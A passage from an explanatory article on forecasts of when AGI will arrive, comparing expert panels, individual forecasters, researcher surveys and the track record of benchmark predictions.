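The condition on the panel's forecast matters. Its median estimate of the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 was 80%. If it does arrive by then, the experts think it equally likely to come before or after 2050. Multiplying the two gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, so without the condition the median date would be later. (Combining medians in this way is only approximate.)

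Alexander forecasts what AI will be able to do, not how widely it will be used. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. His date relies partly on the assumption that METR's time horizon will keep growing exponentially. The date could be too late if AI speeds up AI research, or too early if computing power runs short or models can't learn continuously on the job.

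The AI Futures Project puts more weight on the first possibility. Its members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then speeds up greatly. One of them, Eli Lifland, had a median date for AGI of about 2031 when Epoch AI cited him. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects AGI to take several decades. They disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI, so they could still forecast the same scores for next year.

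Sceptics such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubt that language models can reach human-level intelligence, however much they improve. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Many researchers share some of these doubts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Another 22.3% said that AGI already existed, under a definition that includes intellectual tasks a system was not trained for. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but it shows that researchers are far from agreeing on what current models can do.

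Experts agree more about the near future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no date for AGI, but projects that general-purpose AI will improve in many specialised fields by 2028 to 2030. It adds that extrapolated trends suggest research-level performance in scientific fields within a few years. It also reports that experts disagree about the extent and timing of these advances, and about how predictable sudden new abilities are. The 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected AI agents to get better at programming, mathematics and eventually AI development, but disagreed about what would happen after that.

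### Whether the longer forecasts are also too slow

Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad, but this does not mean that forecasts of AGI must be too slow. The three misses are not fully independent, because better mathematical reasoning contributed to progress on all three. Forecasters also adapted quickly. By 2023 some had predicted MATH and MMLU well, and by 2025 the median forecast was about right on some benchmarks and overestimated progress on one.

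Forecasting AGI also requires estimating how far success on well-defined tests will extend to all kinds of work, which benchmark forecasts leave out. A person can underestimate next year's scores and still overestimate how much those scores matter. The gap between METR's benchmark trend and the results on OpenAI's own tasks suggests that overestimating their importance is a real possibility. The revenue forecasts are some evidence against this, because even people who expected rapid progress underestimated how much customers would pay.

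The AI Impacts surveys give a different reason to suspect that people revise their forecasts too slowly. Forecasters who take full account of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Researchers' forecast date for machines doing all tasks has moved earlier in three surveys in a row, which suggests that they adjust too little each time. But three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, the first move was only one year, and the forecast date for all occupations moved later by 26 years between 2016 and 2022.

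None of the AGI forecasts has resolved yet. On one of the tournament's questions, the superforecasters gave a 1% probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. Because both probabilities are low, both groups will have been badly wrong if he does, but the result will do little to show which group forecast better if he does not.
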